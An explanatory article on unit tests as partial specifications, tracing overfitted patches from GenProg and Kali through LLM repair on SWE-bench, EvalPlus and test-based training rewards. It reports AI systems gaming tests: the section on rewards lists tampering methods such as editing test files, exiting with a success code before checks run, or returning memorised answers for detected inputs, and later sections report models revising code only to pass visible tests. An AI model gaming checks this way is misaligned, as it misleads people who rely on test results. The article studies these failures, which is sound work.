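# Unit tests as partial specifications of what code should do

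## What a test suite says about a program, and what it leaves open

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, and compares the result with an expected one. If they match, the test passes. Programmers write unit tests to find mistakes and to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. Tests have also become the usual way to judge code that language models write. Benchmarks count how many programs pass, and training rewards the ones that do. Both use test results as a substitute for judging whether the code does what somebody wanted, which is harder. This interests AI safety researchers because training reinforces whatever passes the tests, including mistakes the tests miss.

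The IEEE Computer Society's software engineering handbook, *SWEBOK v4* (2024), defines testing as running a system to see whether it behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite range of possible executions. Unit testing does this for parts that can run in isolation, and the person who wrote the code typically does it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan et al., 2026) divides a test into a setup, an input or series of actions, and an "oracle", which is whatever decides whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. In most unit tests, the oracle is just a value that somebody typed in. A test suite is a finite set of such tests.

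### A leap-year function

Suppose somebody asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and receives this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

A leap-year function that returns `year % 4 == 0` gives true for every year divisible by 4, because the percent sign gives the remainder after division. Its test suite checks that it returns false for 2023 and true for 2024 and 2000. The function passes all three tests but wrongly returns true for 1900. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page, century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

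Any test suite divides all possible programs into those that pass and those that fail. The table compares four programs on the three tests and one additional year.

| Answers "true" when the year is | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 | Years wrong in every 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by 4, except centuries not divisible by 400 | false | true | true | false | 0 |
| divisible by 4 | false | true | true | true | 3 |
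| divisible by 8 | false | true | true | false | 49 |
| even | false | true | true | true | 103 |

All four programs pass the three tests. A fourth test, for 1900, rules out "divisible by 4" and "even" but not "divisible by 8". The larger suite therefore rejects "divisible by 4", which is wrong for 3 years in 400, and accepts "divisible by 8", which is wrong for 49. A pass shows that a program meets the suite's tests, but very little about how close it is to being right.

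The intent behind a request is what the person wants from the code, whether or not they wrote it down. A specification is any statement of which program behaviours are acceptable, and it is partial if it leaves some behaviours undecided. By that definition, the three tests are a very partial specification, because they define acceptable behaviour for three particular years and no others. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) instead reserves "specification" for the perfect notion of correctness itself, as distinct from any document that tries to record it. That meaning comes close to intent as defined here.

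A suite makes a false acceptance (papers often write "false positive") when it accepts a wrong program, and a false rejection, or "false negative", when it rejects a correct one. False rejections usually come from tests that are stricter than anyone wanted. Staats and colleagues give the example of a test that checks for exactly one and a third and so fails a program that returns 1.3334, in an application where that accuracy is fine. A sorting test can also reject a correct program if it checks for a particular order among equal items when the requirement doesn't specify one.

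### Coverage and mutation score

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys ways to measure how thorough a test suite is. The best known is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. In the leap-year function, the test for 2023 takes one branch of the "if" and the test for 2024 takes the other, so the suite covers 100 per cent of both lines and branches.

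That score is accurate and no help at all with 1900. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests ran, and the century rule was never in the code. There is no line for it to leave uncovered. Coverage also ignores whether a test checks anything: a test can call the function, assert something that is always true, and still raise the score. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found placeholder tests with vacuous assertions of this sort among tests that language models had generated. (How well coverage predicts the number of faults a suite finds is an empirical matter, separate from this logical one.)

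Mutation score measures how well a suite detects faults. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and calculates the share that the suite detects, excluding changes that don't affect behaviour. The three leap-year tests do well on this measure too. If "equals" is replaced with "does not equal", the 2023 test fails, and if the 4 is changed to a 3 or a 5, the 2024 test fails. As the table shows, the tests would miss a change from 4 to 8, and a diligent tester would then add a year on which the two versions disagree. But 48 of the 50 such years in each 400-year cycle are ordinary leap years like 2020, and a test on one of those would not detect the century mistake.

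Both measures start from the program as written, so Zhu and colleagues call such criteria program-based. They distinguish them from specification-based criteria, which measure whether the tests exercise every feature of the requirements. Someone who wrote one test for each clause of the calendar rule would have tested 1900 right away, but this approach needs a written rule.

### How much a pass is worth

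Random testing doesn't require such insight, but it does require many tests. A year drawn at random has a 3/400 chance of exposing the fault. The probability that 100 independent draws all miss it is (397/400)^100, or about 47 per cent, so 100 random years catch it about 53 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent takes roughly 400 draws. That is a lot of testing for a one-line function, and somebody has to know the right answer for each year drawn.

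What a pass should do to one's confidence depends on the other programs that might have been submitted. Let p be the share of candidate programs that are correct and f the share of wrong candidates that the suite accepts, and assume that correct candidates always pass. Then

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate programs are correct (p = 0.2) and 10 per cent of the wrong ones pass the tests (f = 0.1). Then 20 correct programs and 8 wrong ones pass, so about 71 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. Better tests that cut f to 0.01 raise this figure to about 96 per cent. On a harder problem, where only 2 candidates in 100 are correct, the figure with the original tests is about 17 per cent. The same tests can therefore be quite good evidence of correctness on easy problems but poor evidence on hard ones.

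The same suite can have different values of f, because f depends on which wrong programs turn up, and that depends on what the programmer could see. Visible tests are those that the programmer or model can run or read while working, and hidden tests are those that an evaluator holds back for judging the result. If a model keeps revising until the visible tests pass, every program it submits will pass them, including the wrong ones. For those tests f is then 1 and the formula returns p, so a pass no longer helps distinguish right submissions from wrong ones. Hidden tests lower f again, and evaluators use them to detect test overfitting, where code passes the tests used to build it but fails independent tests of the same requirement. Hidden tests catch only the errors that their own inputs expose. For example, the leap-year function would pass a hidden suite made of 2019, 2020 and 2400, just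 as it passed the visible one.

### The older theory of conclusive tests

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), Dijkstra argued that program testing serves to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. The problem is worse for larger programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, he noted, the whole program is correct with probability of about p^N. A program with a hundred components, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

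Dijkstra's claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has a finite set of inputs, trying every one proves it correct. The leap-year function comes close to this case because the Gregorian pattern repeats every 400 years. If a program's answer depends only on the remainder after dividing the year by 400, then 400 tests, one for each remainder, would be conclusive. But people learn that the program has this property by reading the code, not from the tests. Dijkstra reached much the same conclusion. He objected to testing a mechanism as a black box and proposed taking its structure into account.

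Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that suitably structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem concerns a criterion for choosing test sets, such as "execute every branch", and requires that the criterion be reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies it would reveal the error. If a criterion is both, passing one such test set shows that the program has no errors, because an error would make the program fail at least one of the sets, and by reliability it would then fail them all.

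For the leap-year function, branch coverage is a valid criterion but not a reliable one. Testing the years 2023 and 2024 executes both branches, and the function passes. Testing 2023 and 1900 also executes both branches, but the function fails. Passing one test set that meets the criterion therefore doesn't prove that the function will pass another. Zhu and colleagues recount that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both valid and reliable for programs in general, after which the field turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations such as coverage and mutation score.

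All of this assumes that the tester knows the right output, but often the tester does not. The literature calls this the oracle problem. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will write a test that expects "true" for 1900. A function with the same mistake passes that test, and a correct one fails it. The same problem arises when a tool copies its expected values from the running program. Liang and colleagues warn that a test derived from an implementation can preserve the violation it should reveal. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a "ground truth" oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. Where formal specifications and other aids don't supply the right answer, the last source is a person with informal expectations about what the software should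 do.

### A pass as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check such as a test suite, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reward for code as 1 if the program returns the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. This definition refers to an "assumed ideal" suite, but real suites aren't always ideal. When the same team prepared its training data, it kept only 6,318 of 25,433 problems as having adequate tests and at least one working Python solution.

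The algorithm in that paper rewards a faulty program that passes the tests as much as a correct one. It samples a group of programs for one problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each program's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight leap-year functions, of which two are correct, one treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and five fail a test. The three that pass, including the faulty one, each receive about +1.29, and the five failures each receive about −0.77. If all eight pass, every difference from the mean is zero, so these rewards do not move the model from the faulty rule towards the correct one. Experiments are needed to measure how much such errors damage a model over a whole training run.

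Xu and colleagues want a test to be "sound", meaning that the reference solution passes, and "discriminative", meaning that plausible wrong programs fail. The word "sound" can mislead anyone who reads across fields. Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never passes wrong behaviour, which rules out false acceptances, whereas Xu's definition rules out false rejections.

The leap-year function earns its reward through an honest pass, meaning that the program runs normally, without altering, detecting or bypassing the tests. Tampering covers the other ways to get a reward of 1, such as editing the test file or making the process exit with a success code before any check has run. A function that recognises 2023, 2024 and 2000 and returns memorised answers also counts as tampering, because it detects the test inputs. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) draws a similar line between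 code that games its evaluation and code that legitimately passes valid tests while violating what the developer wanted. Engineers can guard against tampering by locking the test files, isolating the process and monitoring for cheating, but these measures have no effect on a program that runs normally but computes the wrong rule.

### Three gaps between passing and wanted

A program can pass its tests honestly and still not do what was intended because a test is missing. A leap-year function that gets 1900 wrong is one example. The rule and the correct answer are known, and one more test would catch the fault. Liang and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list can execute every line without detecting that the function has also reordered the original. The natural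 way to close such gaps is to write more and better tests, however much work that takes.

Unit tests also rarely express qualities such as maintainability, security and readability. A function that looks up the answers for ten thousand years in one enormous list would pass every test of the calendar rule within that range, but few maintainers would want it in their project. Dijkstra named adaptability and manageability as concerns alongside correctness. *SWEBOK v4* assigns security, privacy, speed and reliability mostly to system testing, which examines the assembled software. A unit test can check some of these qualities, for example by setting a time limit. Readability can hardly be tested this way, and a requirement that no attacker can misuse the program covers inputs that nobody can list in advance.

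The remaining gap is behavior for which nobody wrote down the requirement. A leap-year function, for example, could reasonably return either "true" or "false" for 1500. Every fourth year was a leap year under the Julian calendar then in force, so a historian dating documents wants "true", and for that purpose the supposedly faulty function is the better one. A programmer who extends the Gregorian rule backwards wants "false". Either answer could become a test once somebody had chosen it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a more everyday example, a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects every copy of the repeated number to be removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

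Haing and colleagues tried to measure how much a passing test leaves open. They deleted some of the requirements from the descriptions of 49 small Python problems and turned the deleted requirements into hidden tests. They then gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, each shortened description and one visible test. Sonnet's programs passed the visible test 94.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1's passed 92.7 per cent of the time. Among the programs that passed, an average of 54.5 per cent per problem for Sonnet and 63.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 failed at least one hidden test. For example, one shortened description asked for the unique elements of a list but omitted the requirement to sort them. The list in the visible test was already in order, so a program could pass without sorting. Every program from either model that passed this visible test failed the hidden test.

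Those rates don't show how often models misread ordinary requests. Some deleted requirements were impossible to guess, such as reversing a string when it contains no letters, and a more capable model would do no better on them without asking. One person also decided what counted as the intent for each problem. For nearly every problem, either all of a model's passing programs met the missing requirement or all of them violated it, so drawing more samples from the same model would seldom have revealed it. The experimenters could measure these failures only because they started with the full requirement and removed parts of it, whereas a user who has never thought about the year 1500 has no hidden test for it.

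## Automatic bug repair: patches that delete features or fit only the given tests

An automatic repair tool typically takes a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, then changes the code until every test passes. It gets no description of the bug, so the tests are its entire specification. Researchers spent years building and measuring such tools before language models could write useful code. Their results show how many wrong programs can pass an ordinary test suite when a tool searches systematically for a way to pass it. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is correct.

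### How GenProg searched for patches

The best-known of these tools, GenProg, repairs C programs by imitating evolution. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. GenProg starts with 40 random patches, each a list of edits that delete a statement, insert one or replace one with another. It copies statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, because a programmer who got something wrong in one place may have got it right in another. Most edits go to statements that only the failing tests execute. GenProg gives a tenth of the weight to statements that passing tests also execute, and it doesn't edit statements that no test executes.

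GenProg then scores each patch by applying it, running the tests and counting the passes, with double credit for any test that the original program failed. To save time, it first runs only a sample of the tests that the original program passed, and runs the full suite only on the patches that score best. It keeps the high-scoring patches, swaps edits between them and mutates them again, for up to ten generations, stopping when a patch passes every test. The score works like a reward in reinforcement learning, except that GenProg learns nothing from one bug to the next.

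Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairs for 55 defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing. They called this a very strong result but said developers would still have to inspect the patches. They had not inspected every one of the 318 distinct patches themselves, and they described two in detail. In one, Python's developers had fixed a date bug by removing 17 lines of special processing, along with a dictionary and a flag that those lines used. GenProg's patch, which was correct, deleted the same 17 lines.

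### What the patches did

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, applied the 414 patches in GenProg's published results and checked the patched programs' outputs against the correct ones. Only 110 patches were plausible, meaning that they gave correct output on every test in the suite GenProg had used. For 37 of the 55 defects, there was no plausible patch.

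Many of the tests were too weak because they checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, where zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked for a zero and did not check the image. A patched program could therefore write the wrong image and still pass if it returned zero. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test. Libtiff's own developers had apparently written those scripts.

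The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could damage the interpreter so badly that the script crashed, and GenProg's checking code, which read only part of the exit status, counted the crash as a success. Such a patch bypasses the tests, as tampering does, although nobody had designed GenProg to look for such flaws. The research group that distributes GenProg's benchmarks, squaresLab, now discourages use of the 2012 set and directs users to a 2015 release with "important corrections".

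Repairing the checks still leaves the 110 plausible patches. Of these, 5 were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 defects. In terms of the formula given earlier, P(correct | pass) was 5/110, or under 5 per cent. This verdict doesn't rest on the researchers' taste. For every wrong patch they had an input on which the patched program misbehaved. (They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did. In those cases there was no bug to fix, and the tool had to infer a new intention from the tests.)

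Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one early return or exit. Qi and colleagues explain that such patches can pass because often only one test exercises the faulty feature. If the tool removes the feature, that test passes and no other test fails.

GenProg's patches for one libtiff defect removed a check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The check was badly coded, and the test suite included a case where it fired wrongly but no case where it should fire. Removing it brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run their own code. A patch to another program removed a check that had prevented a buffer overflow. Other patches damaged everyday functions, such as decompressing files or putting integers into PHP's associative arrays.

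Those suites may have been adequate for the projects' own developers. A developer who knows what an overflow check is for won't delete it to satisfy a test, so no test is needed to prevent that. But a search tool finds wrong programs that no competent developer would submit, and human readers don't reliably notice the errors. An earlier experiment found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising because most of the patches only removed code, and they saw no sign that any of the developers had thought the patches were wrong.

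### Kali, a tool that can only remove code

To test their diagnosis, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. Kali can make a condition always true or always false, insert a return statement so the rest of a function never runs, or delete a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements and accepts a patch if every test passes. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related tools: RSRepair, which tries random edits instead of evolving them, and AE, which searches systematically and without randomness.

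| Tool | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Kali did at least as well as tools that could make many more kinds of edits, because nearly every patch those tools had found amounted to a deletion. Their other edits made the search longer but seldom led to a different kind of passing patch. Where removing code was the right fix, as with Python's date handling, Kali found the correct patch too. Its developers suggest using its patches to help locate bugs, but don't recommend it for fixing them.

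### Stronger tests and no patches

Qi and colleagues tested whether better tests would lead GenProg to real repairs instead of deletions. They corrected the faulty checks and added tests that exposed every wrong patch they had found. This produced a hardened suite, meaning one extended or replaced so that it accepts fewer wrong programs. They then reran every GenProg search that had ended in a wrong patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. When the researchers added two more tests to catch these and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

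One likely reason is that the edits available to GenProg rarely included a correct patch. The edits available to a later tool, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so a patch that didn't pass that test scored no better than the original program, even if it was partly correct.

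Like any test suite, the hardened suite could reject wrong programs but not supply correct ones. Similarly, a model that trains on test results learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. On GenProg's benchmark, the improvement came from information outside the tests. A tool called Prophet learned what successful patches look like from a large collection of human bug fixes, and it correctly repaired 14 of the defects.

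### Student programs with two independent test suites

A controlled experiment needs many faulty programs and a second set of tests that the repair tool never sees. Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues assembled both for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* Their dataset, IntroClass, has 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, submitted by students in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The exercises included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables. Each exercise came with two suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one from the text of the assignment. The researchers produced the other from the instructor's solution, mostly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and finds inputs that reach each of its branches. They could then have a tool repair a program using one suite and test the patch on the other.

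In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair (under its other name, TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Each tool used random selections of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of those tests, with the same proportion of passing to failing tests. It made 20 attempts per version at each percentage, or 62,240 in total. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60 per cent of the versions and RSRepair for 57 per cent.

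The median patch from either tool passed all the visible tests but only 75 per cent of the hidden ones. Some patches left the program worse than before. When a program had already passed most of its tests, RSRepair was more likely to break hidden tests than to fix them. To reduce this overfitting, Smith and colleagues stripped unnecessary edits out of GenProg's patches, which made no measurable difference. They also ran several patches for the same bug and took a vote on each answer, but this helped very little because the patches tended to be wrong in the same way.

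Patches built with more of the instructor's tests passed more of the hidden tests, and the trend was statistically significant for both tools (p < 0.001). Smith and colleagues describe this as an effect of coverage, but they varied the number of tests, and a quarter of such a small suite is only two or three. R², the share of the variation in results that a fitted line accounts for, was also small for every relationship in the study, so the number of tests was a poor predictor of how well a particular patch would do.

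The source of the tests mattered more. Patches built with the instructor's tests did fairly well on the KLEE tests, but patches built with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's. The KLEE suite covered every branch of the correct solution and its expected answers were right, so neither low coverage nor incorrect tests explain the difference.

For example, one student's program for the median exercise returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it with the KLEE suite, and one of its patches returned the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first, even when the third was not the median.

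| Input | Which suite has it | Correct median | Student's program | After GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | KLEE | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | instructor | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | instructor | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | instructor | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. The patch passes all six, but on the instructor's seven tests it fixes one failure and creates two. The instructor used every ordering of 2, 6 and 8, as someone thinking about medians would, whereas half of the KLEE tests repeat a number.

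With a different random seed, GenProg produced another patch for the same program. This patch returns the third number only after ruling out the other two, and it is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues object to some equality checks left over from the student's code, but these are correct because when two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Both patches passed the KLEE suite, so GenProg could not use it to choose between them.

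The students overfitted too, and their final versions often failed KLEE tests. They had read the assignment, which the tools could not do, and had never seen the instructor's tests. However, the course software told them how many of those tests each submission passed, and their grades were proportional to that number. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' patches on the hidden tests. Repeated feedback on a score was evidently enough, at least among beginners, for code to fit the tests better than it fitted the assignment.

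### Real Java defects

Results from six classroom exercises may not apply to professional software, so some of the same researchers turned to larger programs. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four repair tools on 357 defects that the developers of five Java projects had made and later fixed. At least one tool found a plausible patch for 106 of them. For 71 of those, the researchers could build a thorough hidden test suite, mostly with EvoSuite, a test generator that took its expected values from the developers' corrected code. The median suite had 648 tests.

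Depending on the tool, between 13.8 and 46.1 per cent of patches passed the entire hidden suite. The average patch passed about 96 per cent of the hidden tests, less than the 98.3 per cent that the faulty programs had passed before repair. Even when Motwani and colleagues took only each tool's best patch for each defect, 65 per cent of those patches failed to improve the program or made it worse.

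They also measured code coverage directly and used regression to separate its effect from that of the number of tests. For GenProg, the fitted equation was

quality = 94.82 − 0.02 × coverage + 0.02 × size

Here quality is the percentage of hidden tests that a patch passes, coverage is the percentage of code that the visible tests cover, and size is the number of visible tests after normalisation. Raising coverage from 50 to 100 per cent would lower the predicted quality by one percentage point. Coverage had a small negative coefficient for three of the four tools and no significant effect for the fourth. Larger suites were associated with better patches for all four tools, but that effect was also tiny.

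This is weak evidence that coverage does harm. The equations explain little of the variation, and there is little to explain because most patches score close to 100 per cent. The result also doesn't flatly contradict the student experiment, which varied the number of tests and found a modest benefit. But it is a reason not to treat high coverage as assurance that a plausible patch is correct. If an overflow check runs in every test but never has to stop an attack, it is fully covered, yet a tool can delete it and the program will still pass the tests.

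### Adding automatically generated tests

Test generators take little effort to run, so an obvious remedy is to give the repair tool more tests. Motwani and colleagues tried replacing the developers' tests with EvoSuite's, again taking the expected values from the corrected program. For 31 of 68 defects, the generated tests didn't expose the bug. Where they could compare the two kinds of suite, GenProg and RSRepair produced better patches with the developers' tests, as in the student experiment. A third tool, Par, did better with the generated tests, but that comparison covers only two defects.

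Tests generated during a bug repair must take their expected values from the faulty program, because the corrected one doesn't exist yet. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can produce wrong tests. Suppose a function should add two numbers but subtracts them when the first is 10. A generator that tries 5 and 5 records the correct answer, 10. If it tries 10 and 8, it records 2, and any correct patch will fail that test. A repair tool can't simply require patches to pass every generated test, because some tests expect the buggy output.

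Yu and colleagues designed two ways around this and tried them on 224 Java bugs. With jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they collected all the plausible patches it found within two hours and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. With Nopol, which uses logical constraint solving to find a condition that satisfies the tests, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any that left Nopol unable to find a patch.

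The extra tests often changed the resulting patch. With jGenProg this happened in 615 of 810 runs, but none of its wrong patches became correct. For four of the five bugs that jGenProg had originally fixed correctly, some runs now produced a wrong patch. Nopol gained one correct patch, for a bug where the code checked whether a product was greater than or equal to zero instead of strictly greater than zero. Nopol's original patch also required the product to be less than zero. No number meets both conditions, so the code that depended on them could never run, and the patch effectively deleted it. The generated tests ruled out this patch in 21 of 30 runs. Nopol then required the product to be nonzero, which together with the old condition gives the correct check.

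Generated tests are reasonably good at preserving a program's existing behaviour, but they don't show which parts of it somebody wants changed, and a repair depends on that. Another approach is to examine the patch itself. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to sort plausible patches into correct and overfitted ones. It correctly classified 88.35 per cent of 2,274 patches from more than 30 repair tools. That would make it a useful filter, although it misjudged about one patch in nine.

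### Language models and the same problem

A language model can read the bug report, so it has some evidence of intent beyond the tests. It can also write whatever code it likes, whereas GenProg could only rearrange existing statements. To see whether test overfitting persists, Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, ran an experiment at IBM on 449 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. For each task, one automated workflow wrote a patch from the issue, and another wrote a test that was meant to reproduce the problem. The researchers took the patches that passed this visible test and ran the benchmark's hidden tests on them. (The hidden tests sometimes accept wrong patches themselves, so these rates may be too low.)

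With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible test and 50 of those failed the hidden tests, an overfitting rate of 21.8 per cent. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0 per cent, or 58 of 176.

Next, the researchers let the models work on the patches that had failed. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model received the visible test and the error logs and could revise the patch or the test. Each model got 22 more patches to pass the visible test, but most of them failed the hidden tests. The overall rate rose to 25.5 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Claude's net gain was 4 solved tasks, compared with 22 if judged by the visible results alone.

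One of the refined patches was for astropy, an astronomy library. A user had reported that it handled quotation marks inconsistently, turning the double quotes around a null string into single ones. The model's first patch failed the visible test. Its revised patch called the text-replacement function three times in a row, which was enough to pass that test but not the hidden ones.

Hiding the visible test from the model during revision didn't solve the problem. Fewer patches passed that test, but for both models, more than half of those that did still failed the hidden tests. Showing the model the benchmark's own tests for the reported bug worked much better. Among patches that passed those, only 5.8 per cent for Claude and 11.3 per cent for GPT-4o failed any of the remaining hidden tests, which check that existing features still work. This approach requires someone to have already written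 good tests for the fix.

Ahmed and Shinnar's findings are milder than those of 2015. On average, using tests to improve the patches increased the number of tasks solved. Both models are now several generations old, so their rates may not apply to current systems. Stronger models should overfit less because more of their patches are correct before any revision, but revising code until a visible test passes makes overfitting more likely.

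## Small programming problems retested with many more tests

To count the wrong programs that a test suite accepts, researchers need better tests to compare it with. Such tests take a lot of work to write for a large project, but a computer can generate hundreds of them for a ten-line function. Much of the evidence on weak tests therefore comes from two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a description and a reference solution, and averages 9.6 tests per problem. MBPP has 974 problems with three tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to such collections. The extended version of HumanEval, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem. MBPP+ extends part of MBPP in the same way, and researchers have since used it as a training reward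 as well as a benchmark.

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the common elements and then passed them through a Python set, which removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order. In the standard version of Python, a very small set of positive whole numbers comes out in order of their remainders after division by 8, provided no two remainders are the same. The original tests included a case whose answer was 2, 3, 4, which happens to come out sorted. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1, and the function failed it by returning 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

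### How EvalPlus makes its tests

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks for more inputs that would be difficult to handle. It collects about 30 of these "seeds" for each problem. A language model is useful here because some problems only make sense for particular inputs, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce.

Asking ChatGPT for every input would be slow and costly, so an ordinary program makes the rest by mutation. The program picks a seed input at random and changes it according to its type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, cuts or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or alters items in a list. Each valid new input joins the pool, where the program may pick it and change it again. Liu and colleagues used this method to make 1,000 more inputs per problem, with a one-hour time limit.

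Some of these inputs will be invalid. If a problem concerns positive numbers, a program shouldn't be marked wrong for treating −3 differently from the reference solution. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote preconditions, such as n > 0, for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them.

EvalPlus then runs the reference solution on each remaining input and records the result as the expected output. A candidate program passes if it gives the same output every time, with a small tolerance for decimals. It must also finish each test within 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. This method avoids the oracle problem only because someone has already written a correct solution.

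### What happened to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models with the original and extended test suites. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The table shows some of the published percentages as numbers of problems, with one program per problem. A correct program is one that passed HumanEval+.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted | Share of original passes that were wrong |
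|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 120 | 106 | 14 of 58 (24%) | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 7 of 54 (13%) | 6% |
| CodeGen 16B | 54 | 44 | 10 of 120 (8%) | 19% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 26 | 20 | 6 of 144 (4%) | 23% |

The added tests changed the ranking. On the original tests, Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT and WizardCoder tied with ChatGPT, but both models outscored ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

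The fourth column shows f from the earlier formula, the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts. The same tests accepted 4 per cent of InCoder's wrong programs and 51 per cent of GPT-4's, probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a handful of tests won't reach. A suite that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore be too weak for the next. A GPT-4 program that passed was still more likely to be correct than an InCoder program that passed, because GPT-4 wrote far fewer wrong programs.

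### The ceiling on resampling

A weak model can easily retry until one of its programs passes the tests, but this stops working as a way to match a strong model when the tests sometimes accept wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain why in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

For a single problem, the earlier formula for P(correct | pass) also gives the chance that the first program to pass is correct, if p is the chance that each attempt is correct. This chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts make it more likely that some program passes without making that program more likely to be correct. Accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore can't exceed the average of this chance across its problems, however many attempts are made.

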